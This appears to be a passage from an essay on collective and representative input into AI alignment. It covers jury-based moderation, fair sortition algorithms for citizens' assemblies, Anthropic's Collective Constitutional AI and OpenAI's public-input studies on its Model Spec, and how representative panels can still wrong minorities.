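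One system lets moderators choose a jury, then predicts how each juror would rate a new comment. Eighteen moderators who tried it gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in a large existing dataset, and their juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. These simulated jurors are more credible than the invented personas some developers interview, because each is based on a real person's labels. But those people haven't read the new comment, and a moderator could fill the jury with people who share the moderator's views.

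Matching the spread of opinion is most useful when a system can report it, as in "about a quarter of people would find this harmful". A forum, however, has to either keep a comment or remove it, and removing it 26% of the time would be arbitrary. Gordon and colleagues add that readers can't tell from the percentage alone who objects.

Adapting a model to each user gives the closest match to their preferences, and *PRISM-X* (2026) explores this approach by fine-tuning models for individuals with PRISM's data. This approach can't determine what should appear on a public page that everyone shares. Even in private, a perfect match can be the wrong aim. If a user enjoys insults about a minority, a chatbot that supplies them matches that user's preference exactly, but the people insulted have no say.

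### How organisers choose a panel

Governments recruit members of the public to discuss policies in citizens' assemblies. A developer could recruit a panel of raters in the same way, instead of collecting ratings from whoever signs up. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

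Volunteers are rarely typical of the population. Graduates, for example, tend to accept invitations more often than other people. Quotas correct the share of graduates on the panel, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 150 graduates and 50 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs 20 of each, a graduate has a 13% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 40% chance.

Some of the inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is avoidable. Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are a woman with a degree, a woman without one, three men with degrees and a man without one. If the organisers pick a woman at random and then a man who completes the quotas, each male graduate has a 17% chance. Only four panels satisfy the quotas, and drawing one of them at random raises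 each male graduate's chance to 25%. No other method that meets the quotas gives the least likely volunteer a better chance.

Real pools allow too many panels to list, so LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest odds for drawing each one. The fairest odds make the lowest individual chance of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN then adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most and repeats the process until no new panel helps. Finally, it draws one panel using the resulting odds.

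In tests on data from ten real assemblies, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection in nine of them. The largest assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older algorithm and 2.6% under the newer one, LEXIMIN. The public may distrust a draw made inside a computer, so *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) suggests preparing a list of panels and choosing one by a simple lottery that people can watch.

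None of this makes the volunteers typical of people who declined. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the algorithm, doubts that quotas compensate for an unrepresentative pool. The doubt is reasonable, since a graduate who gives up several weekends to discuss policy may have different views from one who doesn't. The problem may be worse for AI developers, who have mostly recruited through online survey and labelling companies whose members chose to do such tasks for money.

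### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which members of the public wrote one. The 1,002 participants were US adults chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers did not control for race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

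Participants voted on one another's proposals for how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not meet. Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

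The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would just miss it. One of the resulting principles is that the AI should give information in the most "thoughtful, truthful and honest manner".

They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The lower bias is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI*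 (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow each principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score answers part of this objection, since the larger opinion group can't impose a statement that the smaller one rejects. If the voting example's two groups were the opinion groups, "this answer is acceptable" and "this answer is harmful" would each score only 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2). Neither statement would enter the constitution, so the model would get no guidance on the point where the groups disagree most.

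The score also protects only groups that the software finds in the votes. The software would probably count an ethnic group that makes up 2% of participants as part of a much larger opinion group. Because the sample didn't control for race, it might not have included enough members of such a group to show what they wanted.

### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's Model Spec is a document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. A third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

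The model's ranking agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the model doing the ranking. It had learned from human preferences, so it might rank as people do even where the document is vague.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In October, OpenAI (2025) published a version of the Model Spec that allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience, such as a speech in favour of a candidate. It still forbids content designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group, and erotica in most contexts.

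OpenAI argued that the study captured people's preferences on specific requests, and that these preferences did not necessarily account for wider risks such as mass political targeting. That is a fair reason for caution, but the public only advised, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more influence over the rules, though only for a research model.

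In January 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), based on the same participants. It includes their reasons as well as their rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, some of them conflicting, for 986 requests. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request.

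For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding moral or religious commentary. The core version has neither, but it does have one for mentioning the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

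This loss barely affects measured accuracy. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answers that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, with either version of the criteria. The two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking about equally well, at 75% for the full version and 76% for the core. A developer who looked only at these figures would see no reason to keep the minority's criteria.

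OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

### When a representative panel endorses an injustice

A panel can match the population perfectly and still vote for something unjust to a minority. Kirk and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in a simulation. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, let them choose a model for everyone, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. All-white panels chose models with higher average ratings across the whole population than representative panels did, but non-white people were worse off.

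Giving a minority more seats or more weight doesn't always prevent injustice, because the minority can be the group that favors the unjust outcome. Suppose the disputed answer in the voting example is a bedtime story about a child with two mothers, and the minority belongs to a religious group that disapproves of same-sex couples. With the same percentages as before, equal group weights would now help block a harmless story. To tell this case from one in which the answer insults the minority, someone has to read the raters' reasons and ask who would be harmed.

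Democracies usually protect some rights by not letting an ordinary vote change them. OpenAI similarly makes public input less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, which include a ban on hateful content about protected groups. But the company decides which rules get this protection, and it could use that power to protect its own interests.

I think the safeguard is still worth having, as long as an outside body helps set the protected rules and the company gives a public reason whenever it overrides a panel. Panels are best suited to choices that wrong nobody, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or how much detail it should give. When a choice affects one group more than others, the organisers should publish each group's result. If 20% of one group and 80% of another found an answer harmful, a reader who saw only the overall figure of 26% would probably assume that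 the answer was fine and not know to ask why the groups differed.
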